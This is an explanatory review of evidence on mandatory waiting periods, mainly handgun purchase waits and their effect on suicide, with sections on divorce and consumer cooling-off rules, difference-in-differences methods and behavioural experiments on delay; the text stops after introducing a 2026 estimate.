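# Mandatory waiting periods and cooling-off rules: what the evidence shows about enforced delay

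## What is a mandatory waiting period, and how could it prevent harm?

A mandatory waiting period is a rule that requires time to pass before a decision takes effect, or that lets people reverse a decision for a while after making it. Governments have applied such rules to gun sales, divorces, abortions, door-to-door sales, company mergers and strikes. The usual aim is to stop people from rushing into something they cannot undo, though some waits exist mainly to give officials time to review the case.

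Maine has had a mandatory waiting period for gun purchases since August 2024. A seller there may not hand over a gun until 72 hours after agreeing to the sale. The legislature passed the law about six months after a gunman killed eighteen people in the city of Lewiston, aiming to reduce suicides and homicides that follow impulsive purchases. In *Beckwith v. Frey* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled that the law is probably constitutional. The judges recounted the complaint of Nancy Coshow, a trained gun owner who wanted a handgun for self-defence. She passed the background check at once but still had to wait three days and make the eighty-mile drive twice. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in October 2026, and according to WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026), the wait stays in force while the lawsuit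 continues.

Supporters of these laws are thinking of a different buyer, such as Andrew Black, a 23-year-old from Vermont who bought a handgun late one morning in December 2018 and died by suicide a few hours later. VTDigger (2019) reported that his parents told state senators a wait of 48 or 72 hours would have saved him. Black had passed the background check too. A shop cannot tell the two buyers apart, so the rule delays both.

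### Three forms of delay

People use the phrase "cooling-off period" for rules that work in different ways. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a research paper from an Australian state regulator, applies it to the right to cancel a contract, the gap between buying a gun and receiving it, and the year a California auditor must wait before becoming finance chief of a client. It helps to group these rules by who must act to stop the harm.

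A hold is a delay before an act takes effect, and Maine's law is one example. It can work without anyone intervening, because a buyer who has second thoughts does not come back.

A cancellation window lets a person undo an act for a limited time after it has taken effect. If the person does nothing, the act stands. To cancel, a buyer has to regret the purchase, know about the right and use it before it expires. In Victoria in 2009, someone who had signed a contract to buy a house could cancel by giving written notice within three business days, forfeiting $100 or 0.2 percent of the price, whichever was greater.

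A review period is a delay during which a third party examines the planned act and may stop it. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and then wait. If the agencies do nothing, the deal can close, so the protection depends on the reviewer's attention and powers. Gun background checks have the same weakness. Giffords, a US group that campaigns for gun control, explains that under federal law a dealer may generally complete a sale after three business days even if the FBI has not finished checking the buyer.

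The table sets out the main laws. The United States has no federal waiting period for guns, and Giffords lists state waits from 72 hours to 30 days. The list keeps changing. It includes New Mexico's seven-day wait, which a federal court halted in November 2026, according to *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (Edwards, 2026).

| Law | Length | What it delays | Can people reverse the act? |
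|---|---|---|---|
| Gun purchase, US states | 72 hours to 30 days | Delivery of the gun | The sale, yes; a death, no |
| Divorce by consent, South Korea | One month, or three with minor children | Legal end of the marriage | Partly: couples can remarry |
| Divorce by agreement, China | 30 days | Legal end of the marriage | Partly: couples can remarry |
| Abortion, US states with a wait | Usually 24 to 72 hours | The procedure | No |
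| Assisted dying, Oregon | 15 days between spoken requests, with an exception for patients close to death | The prescription | No, once the patient takes the drug |
| Online purchase, European Union | 14 days after delivery | Nothing; the buyer may cancel | Almost fully |
| Doorstep sale, United States | Three business days | Nothing; the buyer may cancel | Almost fully |
| Large merger, United States | 30 days at first | Closing of the deal | Yes, at high cost |
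| Strike that threatens national health or safety, United States | 80 days | The strike or lockout | Work can resume; lost output stays lost |
| Share trading after a 7 percent market fall, United States | 15 minutes | All trading | Completed trades mostly stand |

### Five ways a delay could work

If a waiting period reduces the number of people who go through with something, there are at least five possible reasons, and they affect the data differently. In *Projection Bias in Divorce*, a draft paper on South Korea, Lee (2010) separated some of them by counting both how many couples file for divorce and how many complete it.

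The most common explanation is that emotions fade. Behavioral Scientist's *The Case for Handgun Waiting Periods* argues that anger and sadness can drive people to acts they later regret, and that both are often short-lived. The underlying mistake, which economists call projection bias, is predicting how you will feel later from how you feel now. A cooling-off effect occurs when someone changes their choice because the feeling passes during the wait. People in the grip of a feeling do not expect it to pass, so the prospect of a wait does not deter them from applying. Applications should therefore stay level while completions fall. If the emotion passes quickly, most of the effect should come from the first few days of the wait, but slower regrets need longer waits. Consumer Affairs Victoria gives the example of a gym membership, where enthusiasm may take some time to wear off, and a ten-day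 window could easily close first.

New information during the wait would produce almost the same pattern. A buyer might find a better price, or a couple might work out what two households will cost. If people do not foresee the news, applications hold steady and completions drop, and Lee concedes that comparing the two counts cannot separate the effect of news from that of emotion. Other evidence might. If information is what matters, completions should fall most where people have the most to learn, and the wait should have little effect on people who get the same facts on the first day. Lee instead used seasonal differences, reasoning that impulsiveness may vary with the seasons while the flow of news about a marriage does not. That assumption is shaky, since holidays and school terms bring news as well as quarrels.

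A wait also gives other people time to intervene. A relative may notice the plan, or an official may refuse permission. Officials record their refusals, so researchers can count them and see whether they account for the fall in completions. This effect should be absent where nobody learns of the plan. Minnesota requires notice to police as part of its 30-day wait, which starts when the dealer sends a report to the police chief or sheriff. That officer may shorten the wait for a buyer whose life is under threat. Family intervention is harder to observe, but it should make waits more effective for people who live with others than for people who live alone.

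A waiting period can also prevent an act by outlasting the opportunity or the reason for it, even if the person still wants to do it. A special offer may expire, or the harvest may be finished before workers can strike. If a wait works this way, the behaviour should change little when the wait is shorter than the opportunity, fall sharply when it is longer, and return whenever the opportunity comes round again. A wait can block people with good reasons as well as those with bad ones. Ed Cutler of Gun Owners of Vermont told the 2019 hearing that for a woman with a stalker, a wait "could be the difference between life and death". Her need for protection may be most urgent during those days.

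Finally, waiting takes money, travel and effort, which may deter people without changing their minds. This is a burden effect. Because people can anticipate the burden, applications should fall along with completions, and there should be a rush of applications just before the rule starts. The fall should be largest among people who live far away or cannot take time off work, and it should depend more on the number of trips than on the number of hours. The 72-hour wait would have been much less of a burden for Coshow if the gun shop had been next door. However, some people discover the burden only after applying and then drop out, so counts of applications and completions cannot distinguish them from people who changed their minds.

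Longer waits may also have larger effects, a pattern that researchers call dose-response. This pattern is good evidence that the wait has an effect, but it doesn't show why, since a longer wait gives emotions more time to fade and is also more burdensome. A drop in completions may also mean only that people are acting later. A one-month wait pushes completions close to zero in its first month even if no one's feelings change, so a study has to follow the counts well beyond the length of the wait.

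### How researchers test these laws

Because legislatures choose whether to adopt waiting periods, places that have them differ in other ways from places that do not. Researchers usually account for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not.

Take two invented states. In the first, gun deaths fall from 10.0 to 9.0 per 100,000 people after it adopts a hold. In the second, which has no hold, they rise from 8.0 to 8.5. The estimate is

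(9.0 − 10.0) − (8.5 − 8.0) = −1.5.

A before-and-after comparison of the first state alone would have put the law's effect at only −1.0. Comparing the two states only after adoption would have made the law look harmful, since 9.0 is more than 8.5. The figure of −1.5 is right if deaths in the first state would also have risen by 0.5 without the law, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether deaths in the two states followed similar trends before the law, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

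In practice, places adopt laws at different times, so the usual assumption has to cover more than two groups. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) extends it to require that, without the law, trends would have been parallel across all groups of adopters, early or late, and places that never adopted. For years researchers estimated the effects of such laws with a single regression that adjusts for each place and each year (two-way fixed effects). This method can give badly wrong estimates even when the trends are parallel. Suppose deaths in two states would have stayed at 10 per 100,000 without a hold, and that a hold prevents one death per 100,000 in its first year and four in its second.

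| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (hold from year 2) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Late state (hold from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) shows that the regression in this set-up returns the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early state changes by −1 and the late state by 0, which gives the correct effect of −1. From year 2 to year 3, the late state changes by −1 and the early state by −3, which gives +2. The average is +0.5, so the law appears to cause deaths even though it prevented them in both states.

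The error comes from using the early state as a comparison while the effect of its own law is still growing. This is called staggered-adoption bias, and it occurs only when the effect varies. If the hold had prevented exactly one death per 100,000 every year, both comparisons would have given −1. Newer methods compare adopters only with places that do not yet have the rule. Their estimates are less precise, and here they could not estimate the effect in year 3, when every state has a hold.

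This problem should worry a reader of older studies less than the example suggests, though how much depends on the setting. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, assembled 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and found that switching to newer methods changed the sign in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons. Some of those changes were noise, and Hull put the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same check on business journals and found more sign changes, in 18.0 to 25.1 percent of comparisons. The older method is safer when some places never adopt the rule, so it is reassuring that most US states currently have no gun wait. South Korea is a harder case because 46 of its 54 district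 courts had introduced a divorce wait by May 2008, and a national law covered the rest that June.

### Why the delay is hard to isolate

Even a sound comparison can mislead about what the delay did. One reason is substitution, where people reach the same end by another method. If a hold reduces gun suicides but some people use other means, the fall in gun suicides overstates the lives saved, so the effect has to be measured in total suicides. People may also already have the means. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, points out that two-thirds of gun owners have more than one gun, and concludes that a cooling-off period could not possibly affect them. That argument is plausible for those owners, at least where another gun would serve the same purpose, but it does not apply to first-time buyers, on whom a hold should have its largest effect.

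People can evade a waiting period by going elsewhere, acting before the rule starts, or rearranging the act so that the rule does not apply. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* notes that a gun buyer near a state line may be able to shop on the other side. Cross-border buying weakens the law and makes the neighbouring state a poor comparison, because the rule now affects sales there too. Early action distorts the numbers in the other direction. Suppose a court receives 100 divorce filings a month, and ten couples file a month early to beat a new wait. Filings go from 110 in the month before the rule to 90 in the month after, an apparent fall of 20, although no couple has decided against divorce.

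The hardest problem in studying waiting periods is that they are rarely introduced alone. A waiting period for guns often comes with a background check or a permit. Wood (2020) describes the early American waits as having two purposes, to let police check the buyer and to let tempers cool. The federal five-day handgun wait began in 1994 and lapsed in 1998, when an instant check replaced it. The delay and the check changed together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Vermont adopted a 72-hour wait in 2023 in a law that also required safe storage at home and widened the use of risk prevention orders (Kinzel, 2023, *Vermont gun bill with 72-hour waiting period becomes law without governor's signature*).

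The effect of a waiting period for divorce is also hard to separate from the effects of other measures. Many South Korean courts offered free counselling that shortened the wait, in some from three weeks to one, so couples with the shorter wait also got more advice. In the United States, Lee notes, divorce waits were usually introduced with no-fault divorce, a much larger change that made divorce easier, not harder.

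Putting each rule into the regression separately does not fully separate their effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that when effects vary between places or over time, the estimate for one law can include part of the effect of another. Better evidence comes from places where the delay changed and little else did. The effect of Maine's 72-hour wait is hard to isolate because the state adopted it as one of several gun measures after the Lewiston shooting, even though the wait runs at the same time as any background check and the law added only the wait for a buyer like Coshow.

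## Does waiting change what people choose in experiments?

Experimenters can assign a wait at random and keep everything else the same, which legislatures almost never do. Several teams have tested delays of ten minutes to a month this way. Waiting usually changed some people's choices, but fading emotion explains less of the change than the phrase "cooling-off period" suggests. In the best-controlled studies, people seem to have used the time to think.

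### Why a passing feeling can distort a choice

Much of the theory behind cooling-off rules goes back to *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996), an essay on why people act against their own interests, often knowingly. Loewenstein attributed this to "visceral factors", such as hunger, pain, anger, sexual desire and craving. People in such a state want to relieve it more than they want almost anything else. When they are not in it, they underestimate its effect, both on their own future behaviour and on other people's. The stronger the state, the less control people have. A slightly sleepy person may sensibly leave work early, but a very sleepy one can fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. A mandatory wait stops high-pressure salespeople from insisting on an immediate answer, which Loewenstein suggested they do because they know these states subside.

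Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned part of this idea into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be hungry or full. Someone who is now in state s′ predicts their later satisfaction as

(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′).

The number α measures projection bias. When α is 0, people predict their future feelings correctly, and when it is 1, they assume that today's feelings will last. At values in between, they know which way their feelings will change but underestimate how much.

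Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) that shows this pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either at a time of day when they could expect to be hungry or at one when they could expect to be full. The table gives the share who picked an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
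| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers who expected to be full later knew they would want the chocolate less, but 42 percent still chose it, compared with 26 percent of workers who were full both times. Among workers who were hungry both times, 78 percent chose it, so 42 percent is about a third of the way between the two. If the share of people choosing chocolate can stand in for strength of desire, α is roughly 0.3.

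This could lead to a regretted purchase. Suppose a buyer is considering a $600 rowing machine that will last 1,000 days. On an average day the machine is worth 50 cents to the buyer, or $500 over its life, so it is a bad buy. But the buyer enters the shop in a burst of enthusiasm, when a day's rowing seems worth $1. With α at 0.4, the buyer values each future day at 0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $1.00 = $0.70, or $700 in all, and buys the machine. If the shop had to hold the machine for three days and the enthusiasm had gone by then, the buyer would value it at $500 and decline to pay $600.

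Loewenstein and colleagues showed that people with this bias buy too much rather than too little, because they can come back tomorrow if they wrongly decline but usually can't undo a purchase. Suppose a shopper is enthusiastic one day in ten, and that moods on different days are unrelated. Over twenty visits to the shop, the chance of buying the machine is 88 percent. If the shopper must be enthusiastic both when ordering and when collecting, the chance falls to 18 percent.

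That large effect depends on the mood passing quickly. A hold can also block a good purchase. The rowing machine is worth buying at $400, but a buyer who came to collect it on a gloomy day, when rowing seemed worth only 10 cents, would value it at $340 and decide not to buy it.

There is some evidence of projection bias in real purchases. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2018) cites two studies. Conlin and colleagues (2007) found signs of it in catalogue orders for clothes around sudden changes in the weather. Busse and colleagues (2015) linked purchases of convertibles to the weather at the time, which should matter little to someone who will own the car for years. Chang and colleagues (2018) found that daily air pollution affects whether people buy or cancel health insurance. They thought projection bias might explain this, but a simpler possible explanation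 is that smog draws attention to health. None of these studies tested a wait, but they suggest that conditions on the day influence large purchases, which is the problem a waiting period would have to solve.

### Does anger fade?

The ultimatum game is a convenient way to study anger. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, giving up money to punish the proposer.

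*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports an ultimatum game with 168 students in Maastricht, in which one player offered another a share of 10 euros and both got nothing if the offer was rejected. Some responders answered at once, and others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Nobody who answered at once accepted an offer of 1 euro, compared with 66 percent of those who waited. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. Some questionnaires asked about favourite colours, while others set intelligence-test puzzles or asked for views on social justice, and the type of question made no detectable difference. Students busy with puzzles had little time to reconsider the offer, so the change looks like an effect of cooling off rather than of further thought.

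The size of the effect is less certain, because each version had only 42 responders and only some of them received low offers. It is also debatable whether the calmer answer was better, because anger had been protecting responders from bad offers. Given how responders behaved, a proposer earned most by offering 5 euros when the answer came at once and 1 euro when it came after a delay.

A much larger experiment found less effect from waiting. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people online, most of them students. Proposers could offer either an even split or 2 out of 10. Responders gave an answer and then learned that they could change it 24 hours later. Some participants played for cash, and others played for lottery tickets with prizes of 500 euros, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes. Each ticket was worth one euro on average.

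| Payment | Responders offered 2 out of 10 | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |

Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, but their data support this only weakly. In the lottery group, eleven people switched from rejecting to accepting and three switched the other way. That is significant on their one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test gives about 0.057. The groups are also too small for the difference between a 7-point fall in the lottery group and a 3-point fall in the cash group to show that the stakes mattered.

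It is also unclear whether anyone's anger had gone. When participants recalled how they felt at the final decision, those with the unfair offer reported more anger than those with the even split, and the cash and lottery groups reported similar levels. Nine of the eleven lottery players who changed their minds said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. They may still have been angry but decided that revenge was not worth giving up the tickets.

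The cash result is the closest here to a failed replication of Grimm and Mengel, but the designs differ in a way that may matter. Unlike the Maastricht students, the online players had already answered when their wait began, and people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. Also, 84 percent of the Maastricht students who answered at once turned down 2 euros, about twice the share of online cash players who did so, and an unusually angry group has more room to calm down.

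Of the 135 online players who first accepted the unfair split, nine rejected it a day later. The researchers did not report why. Some of the nine may have spent the day dwelling on the insult, but a few people will change an answer for no reason. Twenty of the 71 who first rejected the split moved towards accepting it, so the wait calmed more people than it provoked.

### Waiting before and after the options are known

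If people use a wait to think, it should help only when they already know their options. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested this in *Waiting to Choose*. They paid 122 online workers $20 for the tedious job of counting zeros in tables of digits. Each worker divided the tables between two one-hour work periods, and putting work off usually meant doing more of it. In one version, the choices ranged from doing 40 tables in the first period to doing 60 in the second. Workers could not leave sooner by doing the work early, so the main effect of postponing it was a larger total.

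The researchers assigned the workers to four groups at random.

| What the worker did | Average tables put in the first work period |
|---|---|
| Saw the options and chose at once | 30.4 |
| Saw the options, waited an hour, then chose | 35.4 |
| Waited an hour, saw the options, then chose at once | 29.1 |
| Saw the options and chose at once, for work starting an hour later | 31.6 |

Waiting an hour after seeing the options raised the figure by 17 percent (p = 0.02), while waiting an hour before seeing them had no detectable effect. The workers in the last row also chose less patiently than those who waited after seeing the options, so having the work in the future did not by itself produce the same patience.

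The workers might have asked someone for advice during the hour, so Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation. They found a similar rise of 14 percent. They also gave these participants a surprise test of questions with tempting wrong answers. People who had waited did no better on it, so the wait had helped only with the decision they had been able to think about and had not made them more careful in general.

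This is closer to working out the consequences of facts one already has than to cooling off, since counting zeros arouses no strong feeling. For a law, this means that when the wait starts matters. A gun buyer's waiting period begins after the buyer has chosen the gun and seen the price, so the buyer has something to think over. Weeks spent waiting for a first appointment, before anyone has explained the options, may do no good.

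### Food, flour and the cost of waiting

The effect also appeared in a shop, though other differences between the groups could account for part of it. In Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers of a small grocery a coupon for flour. It was worth one bag on the first day it was valid and an extra bag for each day the customer held on to it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon at once, 25 percent took the single bag, compared with 9 percent of those whose coupon became valid the next day. But the first group was already in the shop, while the second had to come back whatever they decided. The second group may also have trusted the coupon more once a day had passed.

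The effects of longer waits are harder to interpret. Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, found that people chose more patiently when told about a decision a month ahead. But Imas and colleagues point out that during a month people can also learn new facts, talk to others or get used to waiting.

Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020), in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, tested the idea in American supermarkets by offering low-income shoppers 30 percent off fruit and vegetables. Some shoppers learned of the discount in the shop, and others 4 to 48 hours before the trip. Advance notice raised spending on fruit and vegetables by 29 percent. That estimate is probably imprecise, because each group had only about 140 to 190 shoppers, and a 21 percent rise from another change in the same experiment was not statistically significant.

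The wait also put some people off by adding a burden: shoppers had to spend a few minutes on a phone task during the 4-to-48-hour window or lose the discount for that trip. In the 2019 part of the study, where everyone received the same healthy discount, shoppers with the wait completed an average of 2.6 of the four possible trips, compared with 3.0 for those without it. If spending on fruit and vegetables rose by 29 percent per completed trip, the total over all the subsidised trips would rise by only about 9 percent.

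Shoppers who waited also got a reminder in the aisle about the discount, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many would have forgotten it without the reminder. Forgetting is a real risk when a law makes people wait days after an explanation.

### When people impose a wait on others

Voters and legislators seem to like waiting periods. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) examined what people expect from them. In a survey experiment, 2,702 American adults set rules for a stranger playing a game of risk. The player could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, but one hid a "curveball" that wiped out all the winnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and one group could also make the player wait a day before choosing.

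In that group, 38.7 percent imposed the wait, and 64.5 percent set a cap, about the same as the 67.9 percent in a group that could not impose a wait. Offering the extra tool mainly increased the share of people who interfered in some way, to 78.0 percent compared with 67.9 percent. Grossmann also varied the timing without letting rule-makers choose it. Telling them that the player would have a day to think, or could revise a first choice the next day, made no difference to their caps.

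Yet the rule-makers predicted that a player with a day to think would open about one box fewer, and most approved, because they thought players opened too many. On average, they thought 9.6 boxes was the right number but expected players to open 11.4. Opening 12 or 13 gives the highest average winnings. Players can reasonably prefer less risk than that, but the rule-makers hoped the wait would bring players closer to the caution they themselves preferred, rather than help players avoid a mistake. Grossmann warns that a calculating game like this may have little bearing on decisions about guns or abortion, where feelings run higher. Only four people actually played, so the experiment measured beliefs about waiting, not its effects.

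### What short experiments leave open

Anger over 2 euros is a poor proxy for the despair or rage that gun laws are meant to address. A legal waiting period could have a larger effect, because there is more feeling to fade, or none, because the feeling outlasts the wait. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients near the end of life, whose will to live shifted by an average of 30 percent within 12 hours and by more than 60 percent within 30 days. If other serious emotional states change like this, a wait of a few days would outlast some of the swings but not others.

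The experiments also give little help in deciding how long a wait should be, and they can't show whether three days would work better than one or ten. Grimm and Mengel, Oechssler and colleagues, and Imas and colleagues each compared a single length of wait with no wait. The supermarket shoppers chose their own time within the 4-to-48-hour window, so any difference between short and long waits might arise because people who plan ahead differ from people who don't.

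The online ultimatum game also differs from a hold in what happens to people who do nothing. Inaction during a hold stops the purchase, but a player who ignored the second email kept the original answer, as under a cancellation window. About 93 percent of those with an unfair offer came back to decide again. They had a link in their inbox and didn't have to travel. A hold could have a larger effect than the 24-hour experiment suggests, but some of the extra effect would come from inconvenience.

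Legal waits also apply to people who sought out what they are waiting for, whereas the experiments used volunteers who received an offer at random. Many of the people facing legal waits will have thought it over before they applied. They may also have substitutes, which laboratory participants lack. A student who has to wait ten minutes, for example, cannot get the same 2 euros from someone else.

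## Do handgun waiting periods reduce suicide?

Handgun waiting periods probably prevent some suicides. The more careful studies of American state laws find that a delay of a few days cuts gun suicides by about 3 to 5 percent, with little sign that people switch to other methods. Some researchers report much larger effects, but these are hard to reconcile with how few gun suicides involve a newly bought gun.

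### When new owners are most at risk

A waiting period can help a suicidal buyer only if the danger passes during the wait, and some evidence suggests it often does. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research by Coppersmith and colleagues (2023) showing that periods of intense suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues) cites a study in which 70 percent of people who survived a near-fatal attempt had deliberated for less than an hour. On those figures, even a two-day wait would outlast most crises. But a crisis can return, and someone who goes to a shop to buy a gun has probably planned for longer than someone who uses a gun already in the house.

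California, where buyers must wait ten days, has the best data on what happens after people buy handguns. Studdert et al. (2020) followed 26.3 million adults there from October 2004 to the end of 2016. None had a handgun purchase on record when the study began, and 676,425 bought one during it. Of those new owners, 1,200 died by gun suicide. The table shows when these deaths occurred.

| Time since purchase | Gun suicides | Yearly rate per 100,000 owners |
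|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 (the wait) | 1 | 5 |
| Days 11 to 30 | 172 | 471 |
| Days 31 to 90 | 154 | 147 |
| Days 91 to 365 | 251 | 61 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 309 | 46 |
| Years 4 to 6 | 194 | 19 |
| Years 7 to 12 | 119 | 14 |

Nine people died on the first day they could collect the gun, and 102 in the following week. Only one died during the wait, but that mostly shows that buyers didn't yet have the gun. It doesn't prove that the wait works, because the wait saved nobody if everyone who would have died in the first ten days died in the next ten instead.

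Many buyers clearly outlasted the ten-day wait. Studdert's team thought some of them had bought the gun in order to die, which would explain part of the early peak. Their intent either did not fade in ten days or faded and came back. Other new owners may have had no such plan when they ordered the gun and had their first crisis after taking it home. The records do not distinguish these groups. Fifty-two percent of the deaths came more than a year after the purchase. A ten-day delay could have made a difference in those cases only if it had deterred the buyer from owning a gun at all.

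### How large an effect is plausible?

The California figures allow a rough check on the studies of state laws. The whole cohort had 6,691 gun suicides, most of them among people with no handgun on record. New owners who died within 20 days of becoming eligible to collect their guns accounted for 172 of these, or 2.6 percent. If the wait saved another 172 buyers, there would have been 6,863 gun suicides without it, and the wait cut the total by 2.5 percent. To cut the total by 12 percent, it would have had to save about 910 people, or more than five for every new owner who died in those 20 days.

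A waiting period could prevent more deaths than this benchmark, because it might also stop some people from ever owning a gun and so save lives years later. But the cohort excluded people who already owned handguns, and counting their suicides would make the share involving a new gun even smaller.

Studies that trace the guns used in suicides suggest a similar range. Edwards and colleagues cite a New Hampshire study in which at least 8 percent of people who died by gun suicide had bought or rented the gun within a week of their death. New Hampshire had no waiting period by then, so this figure is closer to the share of gun suicides that a short wait could affect. If half of those people had changed their minds during a wait, gun suicides would have fallen by about 4 percent.

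### The Brady Act and the argument over which states had waits

The largest natural experiment was the five-day wait under the federal Brady Act. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Act imposed this wait on handgun purchases from licensed dealers in states without an approved system of their own. Ludwig and Cook (2000) compared death rates from 1985 to 1997 in states covered by the Act and exempt states. The only statistically significant change they found was a fall of about 6 percent in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. They tested several outcomes, so a single significant result could easily be luck. Their comparison also could not separate the effect of the wait from that of the background checks that came with it.

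Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, argued that Ludwig and Cook had put many states in the wrong group. Before 1994, Pennsylvania and Alabama had two-day waits and Tennessee had a fifteen-day wait. Arizona set up an instant check in October 1994, so the Act's wait applied there for only about eight months. Because little changed in such states, counting them as newly covered makes a law look weaker than it is. Luca and colleagues coded 16 states differently from Ludwig and Cook and concluded that the Act had created new waits in 19. Researchers still disagree on the number. Arnold and Priestley (2025) put it at 21, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025), and Donohue and colleagues at 29.

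The new coding also let Luca and colleagues estimate the effects of waits and background checks separately for 1990 to 1998, because some states met the Act's terms with an instant check and no wait. Waits reduced gun suicides by 6 percent, while background checks had no detectable effect. For 1970 to 2014, the estimated reduction from waits was 7 to 11 percent, depending on which other factors they adjusted for.

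Those larger figures depend on how the model handles state trends. When Luca and colleagues allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend and kept their other adjustments, the fall in gun suicides shrank to about 1 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In the same model, non-gun suicides rose by about 5 percent and total suicides did not fall. Adding state trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so this result does not show that waits fail. But part of the 7 to 11 percent may come from states where gun suicides were already growing more slowly than elsewhere.

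Permits create a second coding problem. Several states have no fixed wait but require a permit to buy a handgun, which takes time to process. Luca and colleagues counted permit systems as waiting periods, as did Donohue and colleagues. But permit offices also screen applicants. When Luca and colleagues added a separate term for permits, permit systems were associated with a further 10 percent fall in gun suicides, on top of about 6 percent for a wait of any kind. Screening may therefore explain some of the effect these studies attribute to delay. Counting permit states as having no wait creates the opposite problem, because the comparison group then includes buyers who also have to wait.

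### Later studies found smaller effects

Edwards and colleagues used data from 1990 to 2013, covering the years before, during and after the Brady wait. They found that any required delay, including one caused by a permit, reduced gun suicides. The estimated reduction was about 3 percent in an early version of the paper and up to 5 percent in the version published in 2018. All their estimates allowed for state trends. When Luca and colleagues allowed for state trends, their estimated effect disappeared, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, so a true reduction of 3 percent would fit both studies.

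They also checked whether legislatures had been reacting to suicide rates, which would have made the comparison less reliable, and found that past suicide rates did not predict which states adopted a delay. The effect was largest in states that spent least on mental health care, but that group includes California, Texas, Florida and New York, so the pattern may reflect population size as much as spending. Luca and colleagues likewise found weaker effects when they gave small states the same weight as large ones.

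After a state repealed its delay, the reduction in gun suicides persisted for a while. If the reduction had come only from buyers cooling off during the delay, gun suicides should have started to rise again as soon as it ended. Edwards and colleagues suggested that buyers or sellers might not have known the law had changed. That is possible, but dealers have a strong reason to learn when they can hand over a gun at once.

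Donohue and colleagues analyzed county data from 1987 to 2019, using a method designed to avoid the bias that can arise when places adopt laws at different times. They found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 3.3 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 6 percent. The older method, applied to similar data, gave 7.0 percent. The bias roughly doubled the apparent benefit, which is a good reason to discount the larger earlier estimates.

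The effect was strongest among young adults:

| Age | Newer method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 34 | −6.1% | −9.5% |
| 35 to 54 | −2.7% | −10.3% |
| 55 and over | −2.4% | −5.7% |
| All adults | −3.3% | −7.0% |

Under the newer method, only the results for young adults and for all adults were statistically significant. Donohue and colleagues took this as evidence that suicide is more often impulsive among the young. They also estimated the effect at each age from 21 to 85 and found that it shrank from about 9 percent for the youngest adults to zero at around 75. However, when they controlled for gun ownership in a smaller state-level dataset, the age differences were no longer significant. Ludwig and Cook had found an effect only among people over 55. The age pattern is plausible but needs confirming.

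Arnold and Priestley used each county's distance from the nearest state without a wait to estimate the effect of waiting periods. They found that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent, according to ICPSR. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from such a state, as would be expected if some buyers crossed state lines to avoid the wait. Federal law generally stops dealers from selling a handgun directly to a resident of another state, so many of the guns bought this way would have to be rifles or shotguns, or come from private sellers. Border counties may also differ from inland ones in other ways. Still, a statewide change in mental health care or the economy would probably not have a weaker effect near a state line, so the pattern supports the view that the wait itself reduces suicides.

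### The 2026 estimate of 12 percent

The largest recent estimate from a study of waiting periods comes from Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* They used county death records from 1959 to 2019 to compare ten states that adopted a waiting period and kept it with thirteen that never had one. They found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12 percent. They estimate the benefit at about 3,000 lives a year, worth $41 billion.

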